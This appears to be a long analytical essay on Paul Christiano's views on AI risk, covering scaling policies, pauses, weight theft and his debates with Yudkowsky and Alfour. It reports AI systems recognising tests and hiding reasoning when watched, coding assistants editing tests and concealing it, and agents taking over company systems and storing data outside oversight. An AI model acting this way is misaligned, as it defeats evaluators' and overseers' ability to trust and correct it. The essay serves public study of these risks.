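In the near term, Christiano expected more harm from people misusing AI than from AI acting on its own. But with the possible exception of biological weapons, he thought misaligned AI would become catastrophic before AI could teach an individual some cheap new way to kill everyone. A billion AI copies already working in a civilisation would need less skill to bring it down than a single AI advising one person. He therefore thought the first policies could focus on harms people already knew about.

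### When the tests stop being evidence

A responsible scaling policy fails if a dangerous model passes its tests. Christiano wanted two kinds of evidence that a model was not dangerous, and he told Patel how each could fail.

One comes from trying to catch the model misbehaving. The developer tests it in many situations where it could do harm, such as when someone tries to recruit it or a robot rebellion seems to have started. The results are informative only if the model can't tell the tests from real life. Christiano suggested checking this by training the model to distinguish records of tests from records of similar real cases. If it still can't, the tests are probably a fair sample. He thought that at some level of ability the model would almost certainly succeed. The developer would then have to work out what the model pays attention to, which would probably take new science.

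The other kind of evidence comes from trying to create misalignment on purpose. Christiano's example was a model that is trained to get as many paper clips as it can over five days and also learns in detail how its developers train it. They then train it to get apples instead. If it goes back to paper clips after training, it was only pretending to care about apples. If researchers can't produce this behaviour even under ideal conditions, that is some reassurance. He thought they would more likely succeed, and that a developer would then have to show, with a margin of safety, that its methods detect or remove the problem.

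By 2026 the tests had started to lose their value. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leading model, Astra, could detect around half the time that it was being tested. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it.

Tests are still useful if a model recognises only half of them. If it would misbehave in 10% of real cases but never in a test it recognises, it would misbehave in 5% of the tests, which is still alarming. If it recognised 99% of them, that rate would fall to 0.1%, and a developer might dismiss it as noise. The results would be even more misleading if the model mostly recognised the tests with the highest stakes, which seems likely because a staged chance to take over a company is probably harder to make convincing than a staged bookkeeping exercise.

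Rodriguez writes that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. By the standard Christiano gave Patel, that is a failing policy, because the tests no longer supported a conclusion and OpenAI went ahead without other evidence.

### Regulation and a pause in 2023

Christiano's post *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, published the same month as the interview, agrees with it on most points but is blunter. He wrote that developers lacked the security and internal controls even to train very powerful models safely, and that they would have to pause at some point unless protection improved. He thought the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately. He found continuing defensible only because the risk from the models of the time was low, and only for a developer with a good plan for noticing when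 that risk rose.

He did not think voluntary policies were enough. He wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate at once, and that he would have had serious reservations about the policies if he had thought they made regulation harder. He told Patel he expected them to make it easier, because a developer with a policy can say which precautions it takes and why, and point out that a rival does not take them. Without such policies, people can say only that they are worried about some developer being careless. He gave the same reply when Patel suggested that the policies would slow down only the most careful companies. He thought a company might have to compromise because its rivals were reckless, but should still publish what it would do if everyone behaved responsibly.

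In the post, Christiano thought that very good policies, properly carried out, might cut the risk about tenfold, a figure that did not come up in the interview. He conceded that if this left a 1% risk of extinction, people could fairly object to calling the policies responsible, and he wasn't attached to the name.

He also supported a pause, with conditions. He wrote that a lasting, worldwide and enforced pause that covered computer hardware would reduce the risk more than responsible scaling policies would. But it would be costly and politically difficult, so he didn't want it to be the only option. A pause on large training runs in the West alone, while chip factories kept working, would have less certain effects.

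He told Patel that if developers stop for a year, easy improvements pile up and they find them faster afterwards. He guessed that this would make up between half and two thirds of the lost year, so the pause would delay powerful AI by only four to six months. It would be worthwhile if a month in 2023 was worth more than about two thirds of a month later on. By 2023 he thought this was true, because governments had begun to prepare. If everybody knew they had ten years with no progress, he thought they could pretty much achieve the main policy aims. But he thought a pause would do more harm than good if companies spent it building bigger clusters of chips.

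### What the critics said

Simeon Campos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, criticized the policies that October in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He argued that companies in other dangerous industries first decide how much risk is acceptable and then show that they stay below that level. The American nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep serious core damage below one case per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Scaling policies specify which model capabilities trigger a change in safeguards, but not how likely a disaster is before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards are good enough.

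Campaigners for a pause objected more to the policies' effect on politics. They argued that a company with a responsible scaling policy seems to have the problem under control, so it can keep scaling with less pressure from governments. The name also implies that scaling will continue.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied in *RSPs are pauses done right* that a demand for an immediate pause has to specify what would allow work to resume, as a scaling policy does. He also argued that a scaling policy is easier to get people to sign. A sceptic who doubts that AI will become dangerous should have no objection to promising to stop if it does, since he doesn't expect to have to. Christiano similarly argued that policies like Anthropic's make a pause more likely if developers can't put the necessary protection in place in time.

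Campos was right about the missing estimates. Christiano thought there was well over a 90% chance that Anthropic's thresholds would be crossed before an irreversible catastrophe, but this was his personal guess, and no company had to justify anything like it. The political argument was about what companies would do when stopping became expensive, which nobody could know in 2023. Christiano wasn't a neutral judge of this, since he had helped METR develop responsible scaling policies and was a trustee of the first company to adopt one.

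### The end of the promise to stop

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its responsible scaling policy with a third version, which drops the promise to pause development when the company lacks adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer hold back if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

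The reasoning has some merit, because the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place. Christiano had allowed for this in 2023, when he said that a company might have to accept more risk because others were behaving worse. But making a pause conditional on a significant lead works badly in a close race. If four companies are within three months of one another, none has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if all four have adopted the same policy and would prefer to stop. The promise applies only to a company that is well ahead, and that company has the least need to hurry.

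The policy advocate Nathan Calvin put the change on a list of complaints about Anthropic in October. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered him at length, and Zvi Mowshowitz summarised and reprinted the reply. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He said Anthropic's strategy had always been to show that a company can build AI responsibly and so push others to do the same, which works much better if the company is at the frontier. On that view, if a pause made Anthropic lose its position, it would lose its influence too. Calvin's list includes a similar comment from Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place".

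Amodei also gave examples of restraint. Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger protection against their use for hacking. It probably lost a good part of a several-month lead by waiting. So a company can hold back a release without a binding promise, but in Christiano's 2026 scenario the danger arises inside the company before any release. Another of Calvin's complaints is closer to that concern. He says that Anthropic has supplemented its policy with a second, weaker framework that has no binding rules about how it uses models internally.

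Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework already allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI too has paused at times, including for a few weeks in 2026, when it stopped its biggest training run to improve security and do more tests on Astra.

The record therefore supports the critics on the main question. Two leading companies either kept their promises conditional on what their rivals did or made them conditional as the danger grew. Christiano can point to some success with regulation. California's SB 53, which Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, much as Christiano had hoped, but it doesn't require them to stop development.

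### The argument from theft

Christiano's position in November 2026 goes beyond the policies he had defended. His argument in the interview with Patel and the lectures in Toronto is roughly as follows.

1. Developers may set off an intelligence explosion within about a year, and at some point in it they will quite likely be unable to control their systems.
2. They will then need to slow down and hold back a dangerous model while they work on it.
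3. Their security is too weak for this. A model they hold back, or the methods for building it, would probably leak or be stolen.
4. Once another state has the model, the developers can't afford to slow down, even if they see their own systems going wrong.
5. Therefore they should stop making algorithmic progress now, until they can protect both their weights and their research secrets.

The first premise depends on the evidence that AI research is speeding up, and someone who rejects that premise has little reason to accept the rest.

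The premise about weak security is the easiest to defend. A model's weights are stored as a file. Two trillion weights at one byte each take up two terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection could copy out of a building in about four and a half hours. Some companies limit how much data can leave their servers. Research secrets are harder to guard, because a new training method might fit into a short email or an employee's memory. In 2024 the think tank RAND sorted security for model weights into five levels, from keeping out amateurs to keeping out the best-resourced operations of the most capable states, and found that the top level would take much more investment.

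In thezvi, Mowshowitz writes that it "seems impossible" to keep a model's weights from a state if the company sells the model through several cloud services at once. He sees at least some chance of protecting a model that stays inside the company, especially if the model helps to guard itself, though that would mean relying on a model whose trustworthiness is in doubt. Christiano's argument is about unreleased models, so this objection doesn't defeat it, but a company that took it seriously would also have to sell its best models much less widely.

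The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is less certain. A developer with a year's lead can spend some of that year on safety. In thezvi's account, a theft erases that lead and leaves the developer in a neck-and-neck race with someone even less able to do things safely. But a thief with the weights still needs chips. A country with a tenth of the victim's chips could run only a tenth as many automated researchers, and might fall behind again. The theft would shorten the lead and make everyone less sure of it. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on the lead vanishing completely, because a government that fears it has vanished will be very reluctant to let its companies stop.

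Someone who accepts all four premises could still ask why companies can't improve their security while continuing their research. Christiano's answer must be about time. If AI able to overpower governments could be a year away and good security takes longer than that, the AI could arrive first unless someone slows the research. 80,000 Hours' summary of the lectures describes the aim as having the security, governance and risk management "to hit the brakes later when it counts". *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also makes a strong case for "building the brakes", meaning giving people the option to restrain AI if the evidence of danger gets stronger. It treats the practical forms of restraint as the harder question. Christiano goes further by asking companies to stop while these safeguards are still being developed.

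### Chips during the pause

During a pause in algorithmic progress, people could keep using today's models, and Rodriguez points out that businesses have barely begun to make the most of them. Chip factories would also keep running, which makes Christiano's two positions hard to reconcile. In 2023 he told Patel that a pause would do more harm than good if companies kept adding hardware. In 2026 the leading companies are adding chips faster than ever. After a year without new algorithms, far more chips would be ready for the automated researchers, and the intelligence explosion he fears could then go faster.

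He could answer that things have changed since 2023, when he objected that a pause would use up time that would be more valuable later, when people knew more and cared more. If superintelligence may be a year away, there is little to gain by saving the pause for later. A pause would also have a specific purpose now, and the companies would come out of it able to hold a model back, which they couldn't do before. This seems to me the better of the two arguments, but only if the companies use the time to secure themselves. If the pause ended on a fixed date with security still poor, his 2023 objection would apply in full.

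### The third Hinton Lecture

Christiano turned to remedies in his last Toronto lecture, on 11 November. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists the lecture as "Governing transformative AI", on scientific oversight, shared safety standards and international cooperation. 80,000 Hours' introduction also lists transparency and what slowing down would involve.

These proposals address weaknesses in the voluntary policies. Shared standards would stop companies from using a rival's lower standards as an excuse. International cooperation would do the same for countries, and would ease the fear that a pause in one country just moves the work to another. Transparency would give outsiders information that only the companies now have, which Infobae reports Christiano complained about in Toronto. If only a developer can see how fast its research is speeding up, only that developer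 can tell whether it has passed a threshold.

Christiano wants companies to guard their research secrets more closely but also to let outsiders see more of what they are doing, and these goals conflict. Anthropic has already removed evidence from METR's report, saying it did not want to help others go faster. Companies could reduce the conflict by letting outside evaluators work inside them, where they can see secrets without publishing them. According to Zvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of this. OpenAI has also published a measure of how well its base models predict text and suggested that such figures could help people pace progress. The measure reveals little about methods, but OpenAI calculates it itself, and it leaves out the gains from later stages of training, which have been large in recent years.

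Amodei wants some of the same things in law. In December he published a second essay on pacing the frontier, proposing five elements for legislation. His company's draft bill is a reason for caution about where such efforts lead. Calvin says it contains good provisions but would override much state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems.

### Who stops first

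The most common objection to a pause is that China will catch up. In his notes on the November interview in thezvi, Mowshowitz calls this worry far overdone, even if the top American laboratories paused for a substantial period, and regards theft as a much bigger risk. Someone who mainly fears ordinary competition will want to go faster, but if he is right about theft, there is reason to go slower, because fast progress with poor security also benefits the thief.

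Verification is a harder problem. At a conference in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on training frontier models, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak said that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). That seems exaggerated for a ban on very large training runs, which need huge numbers of chips in a few well-known buildings. The objection is stronger against the pause Christiano has in mind, because researchers can often improve an algorithm with small experiments, and the result may be a few lines of code that an inspector counting chips would miss. His pause depends more on evaluators inside the companies, and on the companies wanting to comply.

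Even companies that want to comply have a reason to wait. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), an issue of the newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a mathematical model of two firms in a race. In the model, both firms eventually stop if each can observe the other precisely enough. But each would rather confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself, and the firm that stops first takes a risk that depends on its rival's character and how quickly news of the stop travels.

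Some invented numbers show why it matters how quickly a rival stops. Suppose a firm that stops first loses 10 if its rival races on and gains 5 if the rival follows. It should stop only if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to follow. If better monitoring lets the rival confirm the news and stop sooner, raising the gain to 10, the threshold falls to one half. Evaluators inside both companies could therefore make a pause more likely before any law required one, if each company believes what the other's evaluators report.

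Geoffrey Irving, who worked with Christiano on debate, told Tom Reed in an interview that one could probably list fewer than ten people whose agreement would be enough to slow AI down. They would be heads of AI companies, leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. He added that none of the company heads want to hear this, and that they will consider only steps that others take too. Christiano is appealing to the same people, though he asks the companies for less than MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt.

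Christiano said he saw no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years, but he was talking about natural limits. BetaKit (2026) ran the remark under a headline that could suggest nobody will choose to slow down. He was a little more hopeful about people's choices. He said in the first lecture that people would not build AI as fast as they possibly could, and he told Patel that they would quite likely need to slow the process in some way.

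He has some influence over OpenAI because he sits on a committee there that can halt the release of a model. But the pause he wants would have to begin months earlier, in research on models that the company may never release.

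## Where does he disagree with Yudkowsky and MIRI?

Christiano asks AI companies for less than MIRI does because he is less certain the companies will fail. He agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI could take control from people for good, that this may happen soon, and that no existing plan is likely to work without a lot of changes. The two differ most over how much people can learn from weaker systems before building one that could overpower humanity. Yudkowsky thinks people will learn so little that disaster is almost certain. Christiano thinks they could learn a great deal, though he fears companies will go ahead without learning it.

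### MIRI's argument

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) sets out the view of the institute's research scientists that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Unlike the title, their full thesis, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *ai ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, is limited to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". They don't claim that nobody could ever build one safely.

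Their first premise is that training does not give an AI the goals its developers intend. Soares said on Yascha Mounk's podcast, The Good Fight, that AI is grown rather than built. When ordinary software misbehaves, programmers can usually find the faulty line and change it, as they did before the year 2000 with programs that stored only two digits of the year. An AI model consists of up to trillions of numbers, which an automatic process adjusts until the model performs well. If the model then threatens a journalist, no single line of code causes the threat. Soares also described programming assistants that change a test instead of solving the problem. When users object, some apologise, then do it again and hide it. He concluded that the AI in some sense knows what its users want and is doing something else.

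Yudkowsky made a similar argument to Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. Patel suggested that a model trained on human writing would develop something like human psychology. Yudkowsky compared the model to an actor, who doesn't turn into the character. He argued that a network that learns to predict everyone on the internet becomes good at playing anybody, and he saw no reason to think that the system playing them resembles a person. Patel asked whether human text at least improved the odds. Yudkowsky said it might improve them tenfold, which would be "0% instead of 0%".

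The second premise is that lessons from weak systems do not carry over to strong ones. Yudkowsky thought the models of 2023 weren't smart enough for long, deceptive trains of thought. But to imitate clever people well, a model eventually has to plan, reflect on itself and consider how to change the world. He suspected that at some point these abilities would combine into something new. Developers could then infer little about what came next from a method that had worked until then.

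The third premise is that the first critical attempt must succeed. Researchers can normally learn from a failure and try again, but not after building an AI that has the wrong goals and can overpower everyone.

By 2022 Yudkowsky had more or less given up. According to Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), he announced MIRI's new strategy of "death with dignity" on 1 April that year, ostensibly as a joke. In June he published a list of reasons why AI was likely to kill everyone. Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which begins with 19 points of agreement. He warned that he had stated most of his disagreements without argument, and his interviews supply some of the missing arguments.

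| MIRI's premise | What Christiano wrote in 2022 | What he said in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not install the intended goals | He largely agrees, but thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident about what follows | In 2023 he described two ways this could happen, reward-seeking and deceptive alignment |
| Lessons from weak systems do not carry over | He disagrees, because ability rises gradually and researchers can create failures on purpose | In 2018 he said people in a gradual takeoff would see things go wrong while the stakes were smaller |
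| The first critical attempt must succeed | He agrees, but thinks people can learn a lot beforehand | In 2026 he hoped that AIs would find a solution during the intelligence explosion |

He agrees with Yudkowsky on the first premise more than their arguments might suggest. He wrote that once an AI is capable enough, a very wide range of motives would lead it to perform well in training, because good performance protects its influence. He also thought training was more likely to teach an AI how the world works, including the process that scores it, than to teach it a general habit of being nice.

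He also agreed with them that the final stage could be fast. He thought there was a good chance of an abrupt coup that gave people little opportunity to resist. AI might go from only doing research to controlling everything, including killer robots, in less than a year. His 2026 scenario, in which AI overpowers institutions it does not yet run, is therefore less of a departure than his 2023 talks suggest.

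### Does evolution show that training will fail?

Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly making small changes to its numbers that reduce its errors. Yudkowsky compares it to natural selection. Evolution selected people only for passing on their genes, but people came to want things that had gone along with that, such as sex and sweet food. Once they were clever enough to invent contraception, they could have sex without having children. Yudkowsky argues that an AI trained to get low error will likewise want things that went along with low error in training, and that a more capable AI will find ways to get them that its developers never considered.

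In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argued that natural selection is a weak analogy for AI training because nobody was in charge of it. Developers can choose what to select for at every stage, so animal breeding is a better comparison. He thought that people bred to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction) would quite likely be so across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding carefully at each stage, he thought it might not break down until far beyond present human abilities. He drew a much more tentative conclusion from breeding than Yudkowsky draws from evolution.

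Patel raised nearly the same idea with Yudkowsky in 2023. Yudkowsky replied that breeders of people would start with minds very similar to their own, many of which already had the traits they wanted. Selecting for any trait would also change others the breeders didn't mean to change. If they went on until people were nicer than anyone had ever been, those people would be outside anything human psychology had evolved to handle.

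A famous breeding experiment offers some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from a fur farm, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations some pups whimpered for attention like puppies, and after about 30 most of the foxes sought out human company. Selecting for a disposition had worked quickly. But many of the foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats, which nobody had selected for. Other researchers have since argued that some of these traits were already present in the farm's stock. If so, the breeding did not cause them, but the breeders had started with animals they did not fully understand.

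But a fox can't work out that tame foxes get to breed and then pretend to be tame, while a capable AI might do the equivalent. The breeding analogy therefore works best for systems too simple to understand their own training and is weakest for deceptive alignment, which Christiano considers a serious possibility. His answer has to be the other part of his analogy, in which the breeders get smarter along with the animals. That is close to iterated amplification, the method he described to Wiblin in 2018, and has the same unsolved problems.

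Patel also argued to Yudkowsky that children whose parents teach them to behave a certain way usually become that kind of person instead of acting the part for 20 years. Yudkowsky answered that his own parents had tried to raise him as an Orthodox Jew, and that he had learned to comply while hating most minutes of it. Patel pointed out that most children keep their parents' religion. Yudkowsky replied that religions that couldn't hold on to children have mostly disappeared, so the ones that remain suit human minds, and that a religion introduced by aliens would lose many more children.

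Patel also argued that training favours simple solutions, and that a network that is the character should be simpler than one that pretends to be. Yudkowsky replied that training on the internet rewards switching quickly between all the people on it, rather than being any one of them. That is a good reply about the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It is weaker about later stages such as RLHF, where Patel's argument still has some force because they push a model towards one consistent assistant.

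The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits the breeding analogy better than the evolutionary one, but it isn't comforting. OpenAI's training made its agents cooperative and persistent, as intended, but the company had not thought hard enough about where those traits would show up.

### What can people learn before the critical attempt?

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He accused Yudkowsky of running the two claims together. Engineers who launch a space probe also get one try, but they test its parts on the ground for years. Probes still fail, sometimes because a part behaves differently in space than it did on the ground, and MIRI expects the gap between weak and strong AI to be much wider than the gap between ground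 and space.

Christiano expected a narrower gap because developers keep training AI as its ability rises, and he saw nothing in foreseeable methods that would require a model to make one big transfer from a low level of intelligence to a high one. He also doubted that a dangerous AI could hide its abilities until it was ready. Training constantly rewards impressive performance, so it selects against systems that hold back. He expected developers to see other systems do something slightly less impressive before any AI could design molecular machines.

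This argument covers hidden ability better than hidden motives, since an AI can do excellent work and still have different goals. One point on Yudkowsky's list was that a capable AI may deliberately look aligned, which would conceal every other problem. Christiano replied that researchers can study this behaviour in advance by trying to produce it in weaker models. He argued that if they fail to solve it, everyone dies whatever the other problems are, and if they solve it, they can see the other problems and work on them. In his view, hidden problems therefore don't add much to the danger of deception itself.

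He also thought that AI would be useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He expected it to suggest ideas, find flaws in them and propose changes, and by the time it could double the pace of AI research, he thought it could greatly speed up alignment research too. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 is about such a doubling, so people can begin to check this prediction. The result so far is discouraging, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and there is no comparable sign of a surge in alignment. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano named the "continued difficulty of alignment" as one of the two reasons for his alarm.

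A fast takeoff also gives people less time to learn from each generation of models, even if no generation is skipped. Suppose developers normally produce a new generation every six months. Ten years of progress is then 20 generations, and if all of them arrive within one year, each lasts about 18 days. Researchers would have only that long to notice a new kind of failure, find its cause and test a remedy. Christiano would still be right that weaker systems come first, but people would learn much less from them unless AI did most of that work.

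If AI produced alignment research, people would have to judge it, and Yudkowsky doubts that they could. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every field it is much easier to check a good idea than to come up with one. Christiano's own experiments with debate are a reason for caution, since honest debaters could not always find the mistake in an argument they knew was wrong.

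Much of his irritation was with Yudkowsky's confidence. He wrote that society had put very little effort into alignment, and that MIRI would be unable to solve most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for corrigibility, but he didn't think this was much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. He also objected that Yudkowsky tends to dismiss a line of research by refuting one particular version of it, when he would have to show that no version could succeed, including those nobody has thought of yet. Christiano noticed that Yudkowsky is much more open-minded about plans that a future AI might think of than about plans that future researchers might.

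That is a fair criticism of MIRI's reasoning, but Christiano's work since then has narrowed the practical difference. He doesn't share Yudkowsky's expectation of failure, yet he doesn't think any current method has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence. His assessment is stronger evidence of difficulty than MIRI's failures because nobody can attribute it to pessimism, although his standard for success is very strict.

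He thinks the larger problem is institutional. In most engineering, makers have to solve a problem because their product won't work until they do. Developers can probably build valuable AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late. In his view, the research is hard but possible, and companies may skip it. OpenAI gave an example of what he meant when it released its Astra model even though its testers could not tell whether it was safe.

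The two views also lead to different plans. If people can't learn step by step, they seem to need one decisive action, which Yudkowsky has called a "pivotal act". A developer with a powerful, aligned AI would use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, for example by restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano thought this was misguided because aligned AI could lower the danger through many ordinary contributions, such as better alignment research, convincing demonstrations of the risk, and taking the opportunities a hostile AI would need to grow. He also pointed out that a company strong enough to impose such a policy could impose anything else it liked. He thought governments would see the company as a threat to their existence, and that Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly they would react. Ordinary attempts to change policy might be unlikely to work, but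 he gave them a higher chance of success than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving.

### The argument about jumps, and a bet

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky spent weeks looking for a forecast on which they clearly disagreed. At one point Yudkowsky thought an event had already refuted Christiano. A program called EfficientZero had apparently learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. An outside estimate was that the strongest comparable version of its predecessor, DeepMind's MuZero, would have needed about four times as many frames.

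Christiano was not very surprised. He guessed that progress on this benchmark had been about fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain was not far out of line with the trend. Few people were working on it, and the previous record belonged to a small academic group, not DeepMind. He put the chance of such a jump at 10% or somewhat more, depending on assumptions about the earlier efforts, and objected that people could not refute him by picking out the occasional 10% event.

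Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view depended on transformative AI coming from a crowded part of the field. If it could come from a neglected area, as EfficientZero had, then a huge leap could happen there too. Christiano agreed that something like this assumption was essential to his view. He expected that more people would be working on whatever led to transformative AI than were working on language models in 2021. He would be seriously shaken if clever insights in uncrowded areas produced big applications.

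He has been right about this so far. The systems that alarmed him in 2026 were the most popular kind of model, built by the largest and best-funded companies. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* lists among Yudkowsky's failed predictions his earlier expectation that real AI would come from a small group rather than a large industry.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a forecast to disagree on. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school pupils try to solve six very hard problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that, for at least one contest from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano had started below 4% but raised his figure after looking at past problems and the scores that had earned medals.

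Christiano recognised that whether a machine won a gold medal would depend partly on luck. Mechanical calculation can solve some geometry problems and inequalities, four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold, and AI would get four chances. A former jury member for a similar contest commented that in 2015 specialised tools might have solved every problem except the last. Christiano therefore separately forecast a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* defines this as usually the sixth problem, but the third in some cases, such as when the sixth is geometry.

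Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credibility instead of money. Anyone who had trusted them equally should now trust them in proportion to the probability each gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's probability | New odds, starting from 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI able to win gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| No such AI | 92% | 84% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |

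Christiano was uneasy about the bet. He wished that Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion and that his own forecast were closer to 50%. A commenter said that most people in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and put the probability above 16%.

On 19 July 2025 an OpenAI researcher, Alexander Wei, announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to his account, quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model solved five of the six problems under the contestants' time limits, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score, for answers that the contest's officials had graded.

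Readers disagreed at first about whether this settled the matter. The original challenge, which Christiano had used for his definition, required publicly released software and computer-checkable proofs, and OpenAI had provided neither. The date was also unclear, because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025. In a comment on the betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had said that the test should be an AI built before the contest. Both companies' models seem to meet that condition, and one reader called the result pretty close to a win for Yudkowsky. On any reasonable reading, the event Christiano had given an 8% chance had happened.

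The gold medal result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of two, though Christiano had said it would be reasonable to update less because neither man had thought carefully about the question. Yudkowsky had also considered a gold medal unlikely, and a forecaster who said 50% would have gained about three times as much credibility as he did.

The 2025 gold doesn't show a jump either. AI was already about as good as a gold medallist at olympiad geometry in early 2024. That July, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, although they took up to three days on some problems. Christiano had given bronze or silver perhaps a 20% chance, considerably more than gold. Gold came a year after silver, which is the sort of sequence he expects, and his mistake was about speed. The systems also failed to solve the hardest problem in both years. In 2025 neither company's model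 solved the sixth problem. In 2024 DeepMind's systems did solve the sixth, but it was algebra and the third was combinatorics. In that case Christiano's rule counts the third as the hardest, and they did not solve it.

The result was in one respect stronger than the bet required. In 2022 people imagined special-purpose tools collecting enough points in a lucky year. Wei stressed that OpenAI had not used a narrow method designed for the contest, so the medal is stronger evidence about AI in general. Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He had already reached 40%, for a very demanding kind of AI, in his October 2023 interview with Patel, almost two years before the medal.

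After the bet was announced, one reader wrote that they had lost track of which worldviews had caused the disagreement, and that people had confused slow timelines with a smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. The bet mostly tested timelines. Takeoff itself is much harder to test. Christiano offered a bet on it, giving a 25% chance that automation would make the world economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045, but he admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win it until the world was about to end. They looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, and found none that would settle their disagreement in time.

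### Gabriel Alfour's doubts

On 11 December 2022 Christiano had a long written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a London AI safety company. Alfour was as gloomy as Yudkowsky, but he based his argument more on how people do research than on the nature of intelligence. He thought people were bad at breaking down large, abstract ideas, such as alignment and intelligence, without plenty of numerical feedback, and he gave psychology and philosophy as examples. He concluded that money would not produce progress. Alfour expected developers to spend 1% to 5% of their investment on alignment, while Christiano expected between 5% and 50%, depending on how serious the danger looked.

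Christiano denied that feedback was hard to get. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory and measure whether they were reducing it. If deceptive alignment turned out to be a real problem, he gave better than even odds that they could study that too. Many other approaches have a built-in test. If a method requires people to understand a model's internals, for example, they can check whether they understand the internals of models that are not yet dangerous.

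Alfour thought such methods would break once models left the laboratory. He expected developers to give models environments to work in, where they might, for instance, take notes on the internet. The models would then store part of their thinking outside the network, where a tool that examines only the network would miss it. Christiano asked why this change would happen at about the same time as a catastrophe and not earlier, when people could still study it.

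The events of 2026 fit both Alfour's and Christiano's views. OpenAI's agents stored information outside themselves, in the message files that staff erased without recognising what they were, which is very close to what Alfour feared. But people could still stop the systems, and outside investigators reconstructed much of what happened, which is the early lesson that Christiano expected.

They also argued about supervision. In Christiano's simplified plan, one AI proposes actions and another judges them. Both are parts of the same network and have the same information. Alfour asked how the judge could assess a plan more complex and dangerous than anything in its training. Christiano asked what would make the planner good at such plans without making the judge equally good at evaluating them, and he didn't think Alfour had an answer. Alfour then worried that the pair might become part of a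 larger system of tools and machines that nobody had aligned. Christiano said this only moved the difficulty, because the judge should already consider such effects when it assesses each plan. But he conceded that RLHF, tests with hostile inputs and tools for inspecting networks would do little about this kind of risk.

Christiano and Alfour disagreed most sharply about warnings. Christiano expected to see frightening evidence before a catastrophe, including laboratory models that behaved well until they could disable their overseer and then did so. He thought this would persuade the leading companies. He predicted three to six months of delay if the risk looked significant but subtle. Among the scenarios that end badly, he expected one to two years of delay in the middling case. Alfour thought laboratory evidence would persuade nobody, and that a real AI wouldn't try anything until it expected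 to succeed.

Alfour was wrong about the second point, since OpenAI's agents took over part of the company's systems without any apparent plan for keeping them. He looks closer to the truth than Christiano on the first. OpenAI paused for only a few weeks after the summer's incidents, and Anthropic delayed releasing Mythos because of misuse concerns but continued its research. Christiano himself sounded less hopeful about warnings when he spoke at a research workshop only a couple of months after this discussion.

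### How much of the gap is left in 2026?

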